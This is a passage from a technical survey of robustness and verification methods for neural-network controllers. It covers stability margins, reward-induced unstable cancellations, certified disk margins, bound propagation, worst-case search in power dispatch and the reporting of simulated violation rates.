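As a remedy, Venkataraman and Seiler propose changing the plant during training. They multiply the controller's action by 1 + δ before it reaches the plant, where δ is a random number between −b and b, and the developer chooses b. A controller that works only at the exact gain then does badly in many training runs, so its average reward falls. The method needs no model.

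Venkataraman and Seiler tested values of b from 0 to 0.4. On both plants, a larger b gave a larger disk margin and a higher cost. The method doesn't guarantee a particular margin, and they leave its theory to future work.

On Doyle's plant, training with stronger random disturbances or penalising deviations more heavily reduces the stability margins, though either might seem likely to increase them. Training against disturbances doesn't prepare a controller for gain errors, because a disturbance acts on the plant from outside and leaves the loop unchanged, whereas a gain error changes how the plant responds to every action.

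The type of perturbation used in training also matters. In the running example with independent disturbances, a gain of 1.2 minimises the average squared distance. If training also varies the action by up to 40%, the best gain falls only to about 1.15. This controller is still unstable when the measurement arrives one step late, because stability then requires a gain below 1. A developer who expects delays would have to vary the delay in training as well.

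### Rewards that hide an unstable loop

Optimising a reward can produce an unstable loop even when the reward looks excellent. *Challenges in Model Agnostic Controller Learning for Unstable Systems* (Sznaier and Bozdag, 2025) shows this with the same kind of plant as the running example, but with growth of 10% per step. The task is to follow a target that jumps to a new value, stays there for some time and then returns to zero. The reward penalises the size of the tracking error.

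With the running example's growth of 20%, the controller that minimises this error is

u(t) = u(t−1) + e(t) − 1.2e(t−1)

where e is the target minus x. If the target jumps from 0 to 1, x reaches 1 at the next step and stays there. But suppose a single disturbance of 0.001 arrives. After two steps, a deviation of 0.0002 remains, and from then on it grows by 20% per step until it exceeds 1 after 47 more steps. The controller does nothing about it, because e(t) − 1.2e(t−1) is exactly zero when the error grows by 20% per step.

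Control engineers call this an unstable pole-zero cancellation. The controller contains a factor, z − 1.2, that cancels the unstable part of the plant in the formula from target to error, but the plant is still unstable. The loop is not internally stable, because a bounded target or disturbance can make some signal in it grow without bound. On the plant of Sznaier and Bozdag, the best internally stable controller has a tracking error 10% larger than that of the cancelling controller. An optimiser that minimises only the tracking error will therefore select the cancelling controller if it can find it.

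Sznaier and Bozdag found the same failure when they optimised a very small neural network. They also proved that no continuous controller with a finite memory can match the lower tracking error and remain internally stable. Neither penalising the control action nor adding noise to the target during training removed the cancellation. Adding noise to the control action did, but the resulting controller performed 25% worse.

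The noise also has to enter at the right place for each plant. In another example, a controller trained with noise on its action still produced an unbounded action when a small disturbance entered the target. Sznaier and Bozdag had more success training in two stages, first a simple controller to stabilise the plant and then a second one to improve the tracking. This gave a near-optimal and internally stable loop. However, the method first needs a stabilising controller, and its guarantee covers only plants with no unstable zeros, which a controller could cancel only by becoming unstable itself.

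Margin formulas don't detect a cancellation if the engineer simplifies L first. In the running example, the factor z − 1.2 cancels between the plant and the controller, leaving L = 1/(z − 1). The formulas then give a respectable phase margin of 60 degrees and a gain margin of 2, even though a disturbance of 0.001 can make the loop diverge. Seiler and colleagues assume in their theorem that the loop is stable before any change, and an engineer has to check this for every signal in the loop.

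### What neglected dynamics cost

Instead of training for performance and then measuring the margin, a developer can fix the margin and see how much performance remains. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, for a motor whose electrical part responds with a short extra lag. The plant is

G(s) = 1/(s(1 + s)(1 + τs))

where τ is the length of the extra lag, compared with a main time constant of 1. The controller receives the angle and the speed but not the third state, which belongs to the extra lag.

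They compared two ways of learning the feedback gains. The model-free method estimates the future cost of each action directly from recorded states and actions. The model-based method uses recorded data to fit a linear model without the extra lag, then calculates the optimal gains for that model. In both cases, they started with a high penalty on control effort and lowered it until the curve of L was only 0.59 from −1 or the loop reached a second limit, which restrains overshoot. They then measured the rise time, which is how long the output takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final value:

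| Extra lag τ | Rise time, model-free | Rise time, model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 54.2 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 | 2.15 |

Without the extra lag, the two methods are equally fast. A lag of 0.01, only a tenth of the sampling interval, makes the model-free controller more than 13 times slower at the required margin and the model-based controller about 40% slower.

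These figures apply to a simple linear controller, not a deep network, and Svedlund and colleagues adjusted only the penalty on control effort. They also report from earlier work that smoothing the measured states and actions makes the model-free method much less sensitive. The comparison still shows that a lag too short to notice in recorded data can greatly affect a controller that learns from those data.

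### Margins at one operating point

The formulas so far apply only to linear loops, but a neural network's response to a small change depends on the state. Engineers usually replace the network and plant with linear approximations at one operating point, such as level flight at a given speed. The resulting margin holds for small deviations from that point.

Suppose a small network in the running example has learned

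u = −0.5x − 0.08 tanh(5x)

Near x = 0, the network acts like a gain of 0.9, so the linear formula allows its output to be scaled by any factor from 0.22 to 2.44. Farther out, tanh levels off and the ratio of the action to the state falls towards 0.5. If the actuator delivers only 0.3 of the intended action, which is within the calculated margin, small deviations still die out. But deviations larger than about 0.47 grow, even those well within the limit |x| ≤ 1.

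A margin that holds for every state has to account for the network's full range of gains. Here the gain, the ratio of action to state, is always between 0.5 and 0.9. It must stay between 0.2 and 2.2 after scaling, so scaling factors between 0.4 and 2.44 are safe at every state. This calculation assumes only that the output of tanh lies between zero and its input.

### Certifying a disk margin for a network

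Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, apply the same idea to larger networks with memory. They separate the network's activation functions from its weights, which leaves a linear system connected to a set of simple nonlinear functions. For common activations such as tanh and ReLU, the output w lies between zero and the input v, so

w(v − w) ≥ 0

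This is a quadratic constraint. The possible changes in gain and phase have another. If v₀ and w₀ are the input and output of the uncertain part of the plant, then over any period

∫(α²v₀² − w₀²) dt ≥ 0

which means that the uncertain part can amplify the energy of a signal by at most α².

The proof combines these constraints with a function V = xᵀXx, where x contains the states of the plant and the controller and X is a matrix that makes V positive except at zero. A computer searches for X and non-negative weights λ such that

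dV/dt + λ₀(α²v₀² − w₀²) + Σ 2λᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ 0

for all values of the states and signals. Because the added terms can't be negative over a whole run, V can never rise above its starting value. V is a Lyapunov function, a type of certificate that the next section explains. The condition on X and λ is a linear matrix inequality, which standard solvers handle efficiently. Repeating the search with different values of α finds the largest margin that the method can certify for a given network.

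Junnarkar and colleagues also use the condition during training:

1. A reinforcement learning step changes the network to improve its reward.
2. The solver checks whether it can certify the required disk margin for the new network. If it can, training continues.
3. If it can't, the algorithm replaces the network with a nearby one that has a certificate. This step is called projection.

Finding the nearest certified network directly is hard because the inequality contains products of the network's weights and X. A change of variables turns most of the problem into one that a solver can handle. The solution gives a valid X, and the algorithm then looks for the closest network weights that this X certifies.

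They tested the method on a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod and required a disk margin of α = 0.353. This guarantees gain changes of 3 decibels, a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, or phase shifts of 20 degrees. The rewards, out of a possible 4,000, are averages over three training runs:

| Controller | Guaranteed margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of network without the requirement | none | about 3,000 |
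| Certified network | 3 dB, 20° | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller | 3 dB, 20° | about 1,500 |

The certified network lost about a quarter of the reward but still got 50% more than a linear controller with the same guarantee. Part of the loss may come from the proof method rather than from robustness itself. The method's constraint on each activation also allows functions that the network doesn't contain, and its constraint on the plant allows changes that vary over time, so it rejects some networks that have the required margin. Junnarkar and colleagues don't report the unrestricted networks' margins, and they trained the certified network at half the learning rate to keep its training stable.

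The certificate also depends on the plant model. The controller was trained on the flexible rod, but the proof assumes a rigid one. The proof covers the flexible rod only if the difference between the two models stays within the disk at every frequency. Near its natural frequency, a vibrating rod can respond much more than 1.4 times as strongly as a rigid one. The proof also assumes no limit on the cart's force, which the simulation capped at 20 newtons.

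Junnarkar and colleagues point out that US aviation regulators include gain and phase margins in their rules. They cite the airworthiness standards for transport aeroplanes (Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 25) but quote no required values. Seiler and colleagues give a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of 2) and a phase margin of 45 degrees as typical requirements in control engineering. A symmetric disk margin would have to be about 0.83 to guarantee both, more than twice the disk margin required of the cart's controller.

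Even a phase margin of 45 degrees may be too small for a fast loop. Seiler and colleagues compare measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model engineers use for design. The model fits well at low frequencies but has large errors in gain and phase at higher ones. A controller fast enough to act at those higher frequencies needs a larger margin, so a single required value can't suit every loop.

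### Measuring margins by experiment

Without a model, an engineer can change the loop and watch for failure. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, multiply the controller's action by a chosen factor or feed it delayed measurements, start the plant near its target and record whether it stays there. A binary search reduces the number of experiments. For example, it can search a list of 16 delays in about four tests by trying the middle delay, then continuing in the upper or lower half depending on the result.

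They used this method on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep the pendulum at its end upright. Each training run lasted five seconds. The controller passed if, in five runs out of five, the arm stayed within 8 degrees of its target and the pendulum within 4 degrees of its target during the last second.

Turchetta and colleagues then searched for controllers in simulation. One search considered only the reward, while the others looked for good trade-offs between reward and either the delay margin or the lower gain margin, which is how far the action can weaken. Each search produced five controllers, and each controller had five runs on the real pendulum in four conditions. The table shows the share of runs in which the pendulum tilted more than 20 degrees:

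| Condition on the real pendulum | Reward only | Reward and delay margin | Reward and gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Noise added to the motor | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise added to the sensors | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 grams added | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The controllers chosen for reward alone mostly failed even on the unchanged pendulum, which shows how much the real device differed from the simulator. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the gain margin did better than the delay margin because its measurements were less noisy.

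Two controllers were also trained directly on the pendulum, one for reward only and one chosen for gain margin, but none for delay margin. With 9 grams added, the reward-only controller failed in all five runs and the gain-margin controller in none. With 5 grams added and noise in the motor and sensors, neither failed, but the gain-margin controller earned a lower reward. One controller of each kind is too few to show how reliably the method works on hardware.

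A short experiment can also overestimate a margin. In the running example, reducing the reference controller's action to 27% of its normal strength makes deviations grow by about 1% per step. A deviation of 0.01 is still below 0.03 after 100 steps, so the loop would look stable. Turchetta and colleagues saw the same problem in simulation, where some controllers passed the five-second test but failed longer ones. The binary search also assumes that a loop that fails at one delay fails at every longer delay, but some loops become stable again as the delay increases. Finding the margin also requires bringing the plant to the edge of instability, which is a problem on a larger machine.

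### Stable loops that break limits

A loop can stay within its stability margin and still violate its constraints. In the running example, the reference controller has the same margins whether disturbances reach 0.4 or 0.6, but the loop can violate its constraints only in the second case.

Changes that leave the loop stable can also make violations more likely. At three times its normal gain, the reference controller multiplies each deviation by −0.9 per step. The loop is still stable, but disturbances that alternate in sign can build up to ten times their size, compared with at most twice at the normal gain. Alternating disturbances of size 0.11 are enough to break the limit on x. The margin formulas don't include the disturbance size or this limit, so they can't give a violation rate.

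## Proofs of worst-case behaviour

A proof about a closed loop has to specify the starting states, the size of the disturbances and the limits on the state, all of which a margin formula leaves out. It then establishes a claim for every case that fits the description, including cases that no rollout has covered.

Suppose a network copies the running example's reference controller, u = −0.7x, with an error of at most 0.05 at every state within |x| ≤ 1, and there is no other disturbance. The next state is half the current one plus the error e:

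x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e(t), with |e(t)| ≤ 0.05

A state that starts within the limit stays there, as an earlier section showed for any combined error and disturbance of up to 0.5, so the bound on e holds at every step. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

|x(t)| ≤ 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ᵗ

As the second term shrinks to zero, the bound on the state's distance from the target approaches 0.1, and after ten steps it is 0.101. The only fact about the network that the argument uses is the size of its error. The methods below prove similar inequalities for plants with several state variables and for networks whose behaviour between the tested points is unknown.

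### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns every state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V falls at every step, the state must approach the target. For the copied controller, V = |x| falls at every step while |x| is above 0.1, because 0.5|x| + 0.05 is then smaller than |x|.

With more than one state variable, finding a suitable V takes more care. When the measurement arrives one step late, the reference loop becomes

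x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t−1)

and its state consists of two numbers, the current x and the previous one, y. The obvious choice, V = x² + y², fails. From x = 0.5 and y = 0, the next pair is 0.6 and 0.5, so V rises from 0.25 to 0.61, even though this loop settles. The function V = x² − xy + 0.6y² falls at every step from every state except zero. In this case it goes from 0.25 to 0.21. A state where V rises therefore rules out that choice of V but doesn't prove that the loop is unstable.

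For a neural-network controller, researchers often train a second network to serve as V and then check it. The certified region is usually a level set, which contains every state where V is at most some number ρ. The plant can't leave this set, because V would have to rise. It can leave a box of states while V falls, so the whole level set must lie inside both the region where V decreases and the plant's limits.

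### Reachable sets and bounds through a network

Reachability analysis follows a set of states forward in time. If the copied controller starts with x anywhere between 0.8 and 1, the next state is between 0.35 and 0.55, and the one after that between 0.125 and 0.325. For most nonlinear plants nobody can calculate these sets exactly, so the software calculates larger sets that are certain to contain them. If the larger sets stay within the limits, the plant does too. If one of them crosses a limit, the analysis is inconclusive, because the part outside may contain only states that the plant never reaches.

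Overestimates can grow quickly in a feedback loop. If the software treats 1.2x and the action −0.7x as unrelated quantities, it adds their ranges and ignores that the action partly cancels 1.2x, which is called the dependency problem. The calculated range then becomes 1.9 times as wide at each step, although the true range halves. If x starts between 0.8 and 1, the calculated range crosses the limit at the fourth step.

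The same difficulty arises inside a network. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The reference controller can be written exactly as a network with two such units:

u = −0.7 ReLU(x) + 0.7 ReLU(−x)

For x between −1 and 1, simple interval arithmetic finds that u is between −0.7 and 0.7 and that 1.2x is between −1.2 and 1.2. It can only conclude that the next state is within 1.9, which proves nothing useful. Linear bound propagation keeps more information by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. Over this range ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and combining the lines for both units gives

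−0.7x − 0.35 ≤ u ≤ −0.7x + 0.35

The next state is now at most 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85 from the target, which proves that the plant stays within its limit. Splitting the range at zero removes the remaining overestimate. On each half, one unit outputs zero and the other passes its input unchanged, so the bounds give u = −0.7x exactly.

CROWN, a widely used program, calculates linear bounds of this kind. Its extension α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines and repeatedly splits the problem, a technique called branch and bound, until it proves the claim, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. Other methods pass geometric shapes or polynomials through the network, which can give tighter bounds but takes more computation.

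### Exact search and logic solvers

Exact search looks for the worst input instead of enclosing all outputs. A ReLU unit is either on or off, and its output is a linear function of its input in each mode. An engineer can therefore describe the whole network with linear constraints and one binary variable per unit. A mixed-integer solver then maximises the violation over all permitted inputs. If it finishes, it returns the largest violation and an input that causes it. A network with 150 units has up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of modes, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them at once.

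Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers can check whether any state in the region makes V rise. If none does, V is a valid certificate. Otherwise the solver returns a candidate state, which developers can add to the training data before trying again. Solvers for nonlinear functions usually work to a small tolerance, so a candidate may only come close to breaking the condition.

| Method | Result if it succeeds | Result if it fails |
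|---|---|---|
| Over-approximated reachable sets | The plant avoids the limits for the stated time | No answer |
| Bound propagation without splitting | The condition holds throughout the region | No answer |
| Branch and bound | The condition holds throughout the region | A counterexample, or no answer if time runs out |
| Mixed-integer search | The exact worst case and its input | If stopped early, an upper bound and often a lower one |
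| Logic solver | No state breaks the condition | A candidate counterexample, or no answer if time runs out |

### Certified imitation of predictive control

The proof for the copied controller requires that the original controller tolerate an action error of 0.05 and that the network never exceed this error. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) divides the proof in the same way for plants with several state variables and limits.

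They first choose an error bound ε and design a predictive controller that treats the network's error as a disturbance. To leave room for it, the controller plans with tighter limits than the real ones. If a change in the action alters the next state by at most L_u times as much, and a difference between two states grows by at most a factor L_x per step, then after n steps the plan can be wrong by up to

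L_u · ε · (L_x^n − 1)/(L_x − 1)

The limits for that step must move inwards by this amount. In the running example, L_u is 1 and L_x is 1.2, so an error of 0.05 requires a reduction of 0.82 eight steps ahead and 1.04 nine steps ahead. The second exceeds the distance from the target to the limit, so no valid plan could extend nine steps ahead. Yet the actual state ends within 0.1, because the controller corrects each error at the next step. The formula leaves out these corrections, so the method is more cautious than necessary. Alsmeier and colleagues suggest that a planner that includes a correcting controller could avoid some of this growth, although that would need further analysis.

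The second part bounds the network's error between training points. Suppose the network is within ε_D of the predictive controller at every training point, and the two controllers' actions change by at most L_MPC and L_NN times the change in the state. At a distance d from the nearest training point, the error is at most

ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN) · d

The training points must therefore be dense enough that d never exceeds (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

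Alsmeier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor. The state consists of four concentrations, each of which must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. Every 30 seconds the controller sets the concentration of one feed ingredient to a value between 1.00 and 1.50. They chose ε = 0.05, a tenth of this range, and ε_D = 0.01. With L_MPC = 3.15 and L_NN = 3.5, every permitted state had to be within 0.006 of a training point, which took 6,417,883 points.

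They then ran 100 rollouts of 160 steps from new starting states, some of them near the edge of the permitted region, with small random disturbances. Neither the predictive controller nor the network broke a limit. The network's largest error was 0.00086, about 58 times smaller than the certified bound. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per action, compared with 20.73 for the predictive controller.

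The certificate for this reactor depends on estimates. The value of L_MPC is the steepest slope found at 10,000 sampled states, and the controller could be steeper somewhere else. The region where the predictive controller works is also an estimate, made from a grid of points. Predictive controllers can change their behaviour abruptly when a different limit starts to matter, so the theorem requires each state to have a nearby training point on the same side of any such change. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the spacing of the training points alone doesn't ensure this.

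The rollouts are consistent with the certificate, but they can't replace the missing bounds, because the 16,000 states they visited are a small sample of the region. The proof and the rollouts also use the same reactor model, so any model error beyond the small disturbance allowance would affect both.

### Worst cases in power dispatch

Exact search has given particularly clear results for learned optimisers that schedule power plants. An operator must set the output of each generator to meet total demand at the lowest cost without overloading a generator or a line. A neural network can learn to predict these outputs from the demand at each point of the grid.

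Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, trained such networks for seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. They used a linear approximation of the grid, known as DC optimal power flow. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They solved 100,000 random cases for each grid, trained on 80% of them and then used mixed-integer search to find the worst violation over the whole range of demand. All values are averages over five networks:

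| Grid and limit | Average on test data (MW) | Largest in all 100,000 cases (MW) | Worst case from the search (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, generators | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118 buses, generators | 8.2 | 149 | 998 |
| 118 buses, lines | 1.4 | 15.6 | 511 |
| 300 buses, generators | 15.3 | 475 | 3,659 |
| 300 buses, lines | 96.1 | 693 | 3,449 |

Across all the grids, the worst case from the search was on average 6.7 times the largest violation in the dataset. One ratio, 32.7 for lines on the 118-bus grid, raises this average considerably, and the median is 5.2. The 998 MW generator violation on the 118-bus grid is 23.5% of that grid's maximum demand. For the 57-bus grid, the search found that no permitted demand could overload a line.

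Venzke and colleagues found that the worst inputs lie on the boundary of the permitted demands, where many loads are at their minimum or maximum together. Random cases miss these violations because independent samples rarely come close to such combinations when there are dozens of loads. Networks also have fewer training examples near these inputs. When the researchers restricted each load to between 68% and 92% without changing the networks, every worst case on the three grids they tested fell below 20% of its original value. An operator can therefore train a network on a wider range of demand than will occur in use.

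To save time, Venzke and colleagues made the search less exact than the method allows. They fixed a unit as on or off if it never changed mode in the dataset, which applied to more than half of the units on average. Such a unit could still change mode at an input outside the dataset. The results are full guarantees only if no fixed unit changes mode, and they don't report checking this.

A developer can also try to reduce the worst case through training. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, added a penalty for breaking the equations that any optimal dispatch satisfies. Computing the penalty requires no solved examples, so they could apply it at 50,000 extra random inputs. On grids with 39, 118 and 162 buses, the worst generator and line violations fell by 60% to 64%. On the 118-bus grid,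 the worst generator violation fell from 572 to 209 MW, but the average on test data rose from 0.66 to 3.01 MW, so a developer who compared only the averages would have preferred the network with the larger worst case.

### Penalising the bound during training

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, included the worst-case violation in the training objective and moved to the full nonlinear grid equations, for grids with 57 to 793 buses. At each training step after an initial period, CROWN calculates an upper bound on the worst violation, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to lower it. After training, α,β-CROWN searches for the smallest violation limit it can prove. It tests a limit halfway between the known bounds and lowers the upper bound if the proof succeeds. If time runs out, the previous upper bound remains valid.

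One type of network predicts generator set-points, and a separate program then calculates the voltages and flows in the rest of the grid. For this type, the penalty lowered the proven bound on generator power violations by about 45% on two grids, 81% on another and 89% on the largest. The paper's text gives the reduction as at least 55%, which doesn't match its table. The proof can't cover line flows here, because the separate program calculates them.

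The other type predicts the voltage at every bus, from which all the other quantities follow by formula. Its results for generator power, in multiples of a standard base power, were:

| Grid | Largest seen, ordinary training | Proven bound, ordinary training | Largest seen, with penalty | Proven bound, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
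| 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

On the largest grid, the proven bound fell by a factor of about 800, while the largest violation in the 5,000 test cases hardly changed. The true worst case lies between the largest violation found and the proven bound. For the ordinary network, that range is 0.75 to 3,820, so these results don't establish whether the worst case fell. Giraud and colleagues attribute the large bounds for ordinary networks partly to loose approximations and limited computing time. The penalised networks are clearly much easier to check.

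The penalty reduced the line-flow bound to zero on the 57-bus grid and by a factor of at least seven on the others. These bounds apply to the flows implied by the network's predicted voltages, which don't exactly match the demand. On the 793-bus grid, the penalised network met active-power demand at individual loads to only 84.9% on average, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary network. When the real grid makes up the difference, the flows can differ from those in the proof. The remaining voltage bound on that grid, 35% of the nominal voltage beyond the permitted range, is also too large for practical use, as Giraud and colleagues recognise.

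All three dispatch studies bound a single decision, not a trajectory. Suppose a generator can produce up to 400 MW but can change its output by only 50 MW between decisions. Consecutive outputs of 100 MW and 300 MW both respect the first limit, but the generator can't make that jump. Giraud and colleagues leave such ramping limits to future work. A proof about a trajectory would also need a model of how each decision affects the next input, for example through the charge left in a battery. In the running example, bounding x requires both the bound of 0.05 on the action error and the plant's equation, which connects one step to the next.

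### Certificates for the whole loop

Some recent methods train a controller together with a certificate that covers the plant's motion. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, use contraction, which means that any two trajectories of the loop approach each other at a guaranteed rate:

distance at time t ≤ e^(−ct) × distance at the start

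The reference loop has this property. A nonlinear plant may contract only under a distance measure that varies with the state, so a second network learns that measure.

A proof of contraction has to show that small differences between trajectories never grow. A matrix describes how these differences change, and bound propagation gives a range for each of its entries over a whole region of states. Because of the dependency problem, these ranges can again depend on how the entries are written. In a one-dimensional example from Harapanahalli and colleagues, two ways of writing the same quantity give ranges of −5.75 to 1.5 and −5 to 0. They use the second form because only its range stays at or below zero, which proves contraction.

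The method was applied to a quadrotor model with ten state variables. Checking every combination of extreme entries in a ten-by-ten matrix would require more than 10³⁰ calculations. A known result about such matrices reduces this to 1,024 checks, one for each combination of ten signs. Training the controller and the certificate took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation.

The guarantee applies while the trajectories, and the shortest path between them, stay inside the certified region. Harapanahalli and colleagues note that their definition doesn't require the plant to remain there, so a separate argument is needed to show that it does. That argument is also necessary for any claim about constraint violations.

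Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, certify a property called robust dissipativity, which includes staying in the region. The plant must remain in a stated set for every permitted disturbance and plant variation. There must also be a function V, similar to a Lyapunov function, that limits how much disturbances can affect the output. For the reference loop with disturbances w, V = 2x² gives

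V(next x) − V(x) ≤ 4w² − x²

because the right side minus the left equals 0.5(x − 2w)², which is never negative. Adding this up over a rollout shows that the total squared deviation is at most four times the total squared disturbance, plus 2x(0)² for the starting state. Unlike plain stability, this limits how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances.

Their training algorithm searches for states, disturbances and plant variations that violate the condition, and adjusts the controller and V to remove them. α,β-CROWN then searches for the largest level set it can certify. The certificates for disk margins in the previous section replace each activation function with a looser constraint. Junnarkar and colleagues now use such constraints only for the unknown part of the plant and analyse the known nonlinear parts directly. The certified regions had up to 78 times the volume of those from a method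 that uses constraints throughout. A 78-fold increase in volume would make a region about nine times as wide in each direction with two state variables, and about three times as wide with four.

The check leaves out a very small region around the origin, because both sides of the inequality approach zero there and the software can prove only strict inequalities. The search for counterexamples during training can miss some, so it isn't a proof, and the final verification is still necessary.

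### Larger plants and different plants

The computation needed to generate training data can grow quickly with the number of state variables. Each concentration in the reactor has a range of 0.4, about 67 times the required spacing, so adding a fifth concentration with the same range would raise the number of training points from 6.4 million to more than 400 million. At about 20 milliseconds per solution, the predictive controller would need around 100 days on one processor thread to calculate the actions, compared with about 37 hours for the original set. The network would still run fast once trained.

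Bound propagation avoids this dense sampling, but the contraction method needs 1,024 checks, and that number doubles with each additional state variable. If the bounds are looser, the software may also have to divide the region into many parts. Harapanahalli and colleagues point out that exact checks with logic solvers or branch and bound are also hard to extend to many state variables and deeper networks.

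ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification software, has a category for plants controlled by neural networks. Participants analyse the same plants, networks and starting sets, and try to prove or disprove stated properties over a limited time. The category's long-standing benchmarks include an aeroplane and a quadrotor with 12 state variables each. By comparison, the dispatch network for 793 buses has 1,006 inputs, which are the active and reactive demand of each load. The proof for that network covers only one pass through it, so overestimates don't accumulate from step to step.

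A proof also applies only to the plant its equations describe. The copied controller ends within 0.1 of the target if measurements arrive on time. If the first measurement is one step late and the controller does nothing until it arrives, a state of 0.9 grows to 1.08 and exceeds the limit. Action errors of up to 0.05 can also push the state about 0.29 from the target, even from a small starting deviation, because the delay makes the loop amplify them more.

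An engineer can include the delay, stronger disturbances or a range of plant parameters in the proof after anticipating and bounding them. Each addition enlarges the set of cases the proof has to cover and reduces the network error it can allow.

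## Violation rates estimated from random simulation runs

Random simulation can include a delay or a range of plant parameters without a new proof. The engineer draws these values at random along with the starting state and disturbances, simulates the closed loop, and counts the violations. The result is weaker than a proof because it is only an estimate of the violation rate under the chosen sampling distribution.

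### What the rate counts

Suppose the disturbances in the running example are independent from step to step and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25. Under the reference controller, the state then has a standard deviation of 0.25/√(1 − 0.5²) = 0.289, so the limit |x| ≤ 1 is about 3.46 standard deviations from the target. The state violates this limit 0.053% of the time, so a rollout of 1,000 steps has 0.53 violating steps on average.

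About 40% of rollouts contain a violation, compared with 1 − e^(−0.53) = 41% if each step broke the limit independently. Violations tend to cluster because the state starts the step after a violation at about half the limit, so a smaller disturbance can break the limit again. The same number of violating steps then falls in fewer rollouts. The effect is small here because the loop halves every deviation.

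Clustering matters more in a slower loop. With a gain of 0.3, deviations shrink by only 10% per step. If the disturbances were also half as large, with a standard deviation of 0.126, the same 0.053% of steps would break the limit, but only about a quarter of rollouts would contain a violation.

The reference controller can look excellent or poor depending on the measure:

| Measure | Result for the reference controller |
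|---|---|
| Steps outside the limit | 0.053% |
| 100-step rollouts with any violation | 5% |
| 1,000-step rollouts with any violation | 40% |
| 1,000-step rollouts with a violation of more than 0.1 | 13% |
| Average distance past the limit, over all steps | 0.00004 |
| Largest distance from the target in 10,000 rollouts of 1,000 steps | typically above 1.5 |

A violation rate per rollout needs to be reported with the rollout length and any tolerance used. An average violation size needs to be reported with which steps were averaged, since the average here is 0.07 if it includes only the violating steps.

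Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, report both the frequency and the size of violations. Their neural network steers a simulated kite that tows a boat. The kite must stay above 100 metres but performs best close to that height. They trained four networks to imitate a predictive controller that aimed to stay 0, 2, 4 or 6 metres above the limit, and gave each the same 1,388 random runs of 60 seconds:

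| Safety distance | Runs that fell below 100 m | Lowest height in the fourth-worst run (m) | Average pull (kN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 728 | 98.3 | 227.5 |
| 2 m | 8 | 99.7 | 226.0 |
| 4 m | 3 | 100.3 | 224.2 |
| 6 m | 1 | 101.8 | 222.2 |

Without a safety distance, the network broke the limit in 52% of runs, but in all but three of them it stayed within 1.7 metres of the permitted height. A safety distance of 4 metres reduced violations to 0.2% of runs and lowered the pull by only 1.5%.

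A controller that violates constraints less often can also have larger violations. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested several controllers that move a point around obstacles. An ordinary network violated the constraints in 2.67% of cases and a network called HardNet in 2.97%, but the largest violation was 5.59 for the ordinary network and 1.13 for HardNet. These are averages over five training runs, and the ordinary network's rate had a standard deviation of 1.35 percentage points, so the difference in frequency may be due to chance. The reported average violations, 0.51 and 0.10, are too large to be averages over the same cases as the percentages.

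Zhao and colleagues count an action as a violation if it breaks a safety condition or the limits on speed. The safety condition restricts how quickly the point may approach an obstacle, so an action can violate it while the point is still some distance away, without any collision.

They report control cost alongside violations, measured as the difference from an unsafe command that heads straight for the goal. A conventional safety filter and their own network both had no violations, but their control costs differed. The filter's cost was 1,095 or 379, depending on one hand-tuned parameter. The network, which corrects its action to meet the condition before output, had an average cost of 226.

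### Cost limits in safe-control benchmarks

Benchmarks for safe control also count violations in different ways. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a simulated cart with a pole and simplified quadrotors that move in one or two dimensions. Its constraints apply to the state and the action at every step. Users can vary the starting state, masses and lengths, and add noise, sudden pushes or external forces.

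Each controller's violation rate is the fraction of time it spends violating constraints. On the cart and pole, an ordinary reinforcement-learning controller's rate fell during training, but it still violated constraints more often than a predictive controller with a learned model. Adding a safety layer brought its rate to a similar level, although it needed much more training data.

The fraction of time steps in violation can be misleading if rollouts end at the first violation, as they do in some benchmark tasks. A controller that violates a constraint at step 200 of every rollout is then in violation for only 0.5% of steps.

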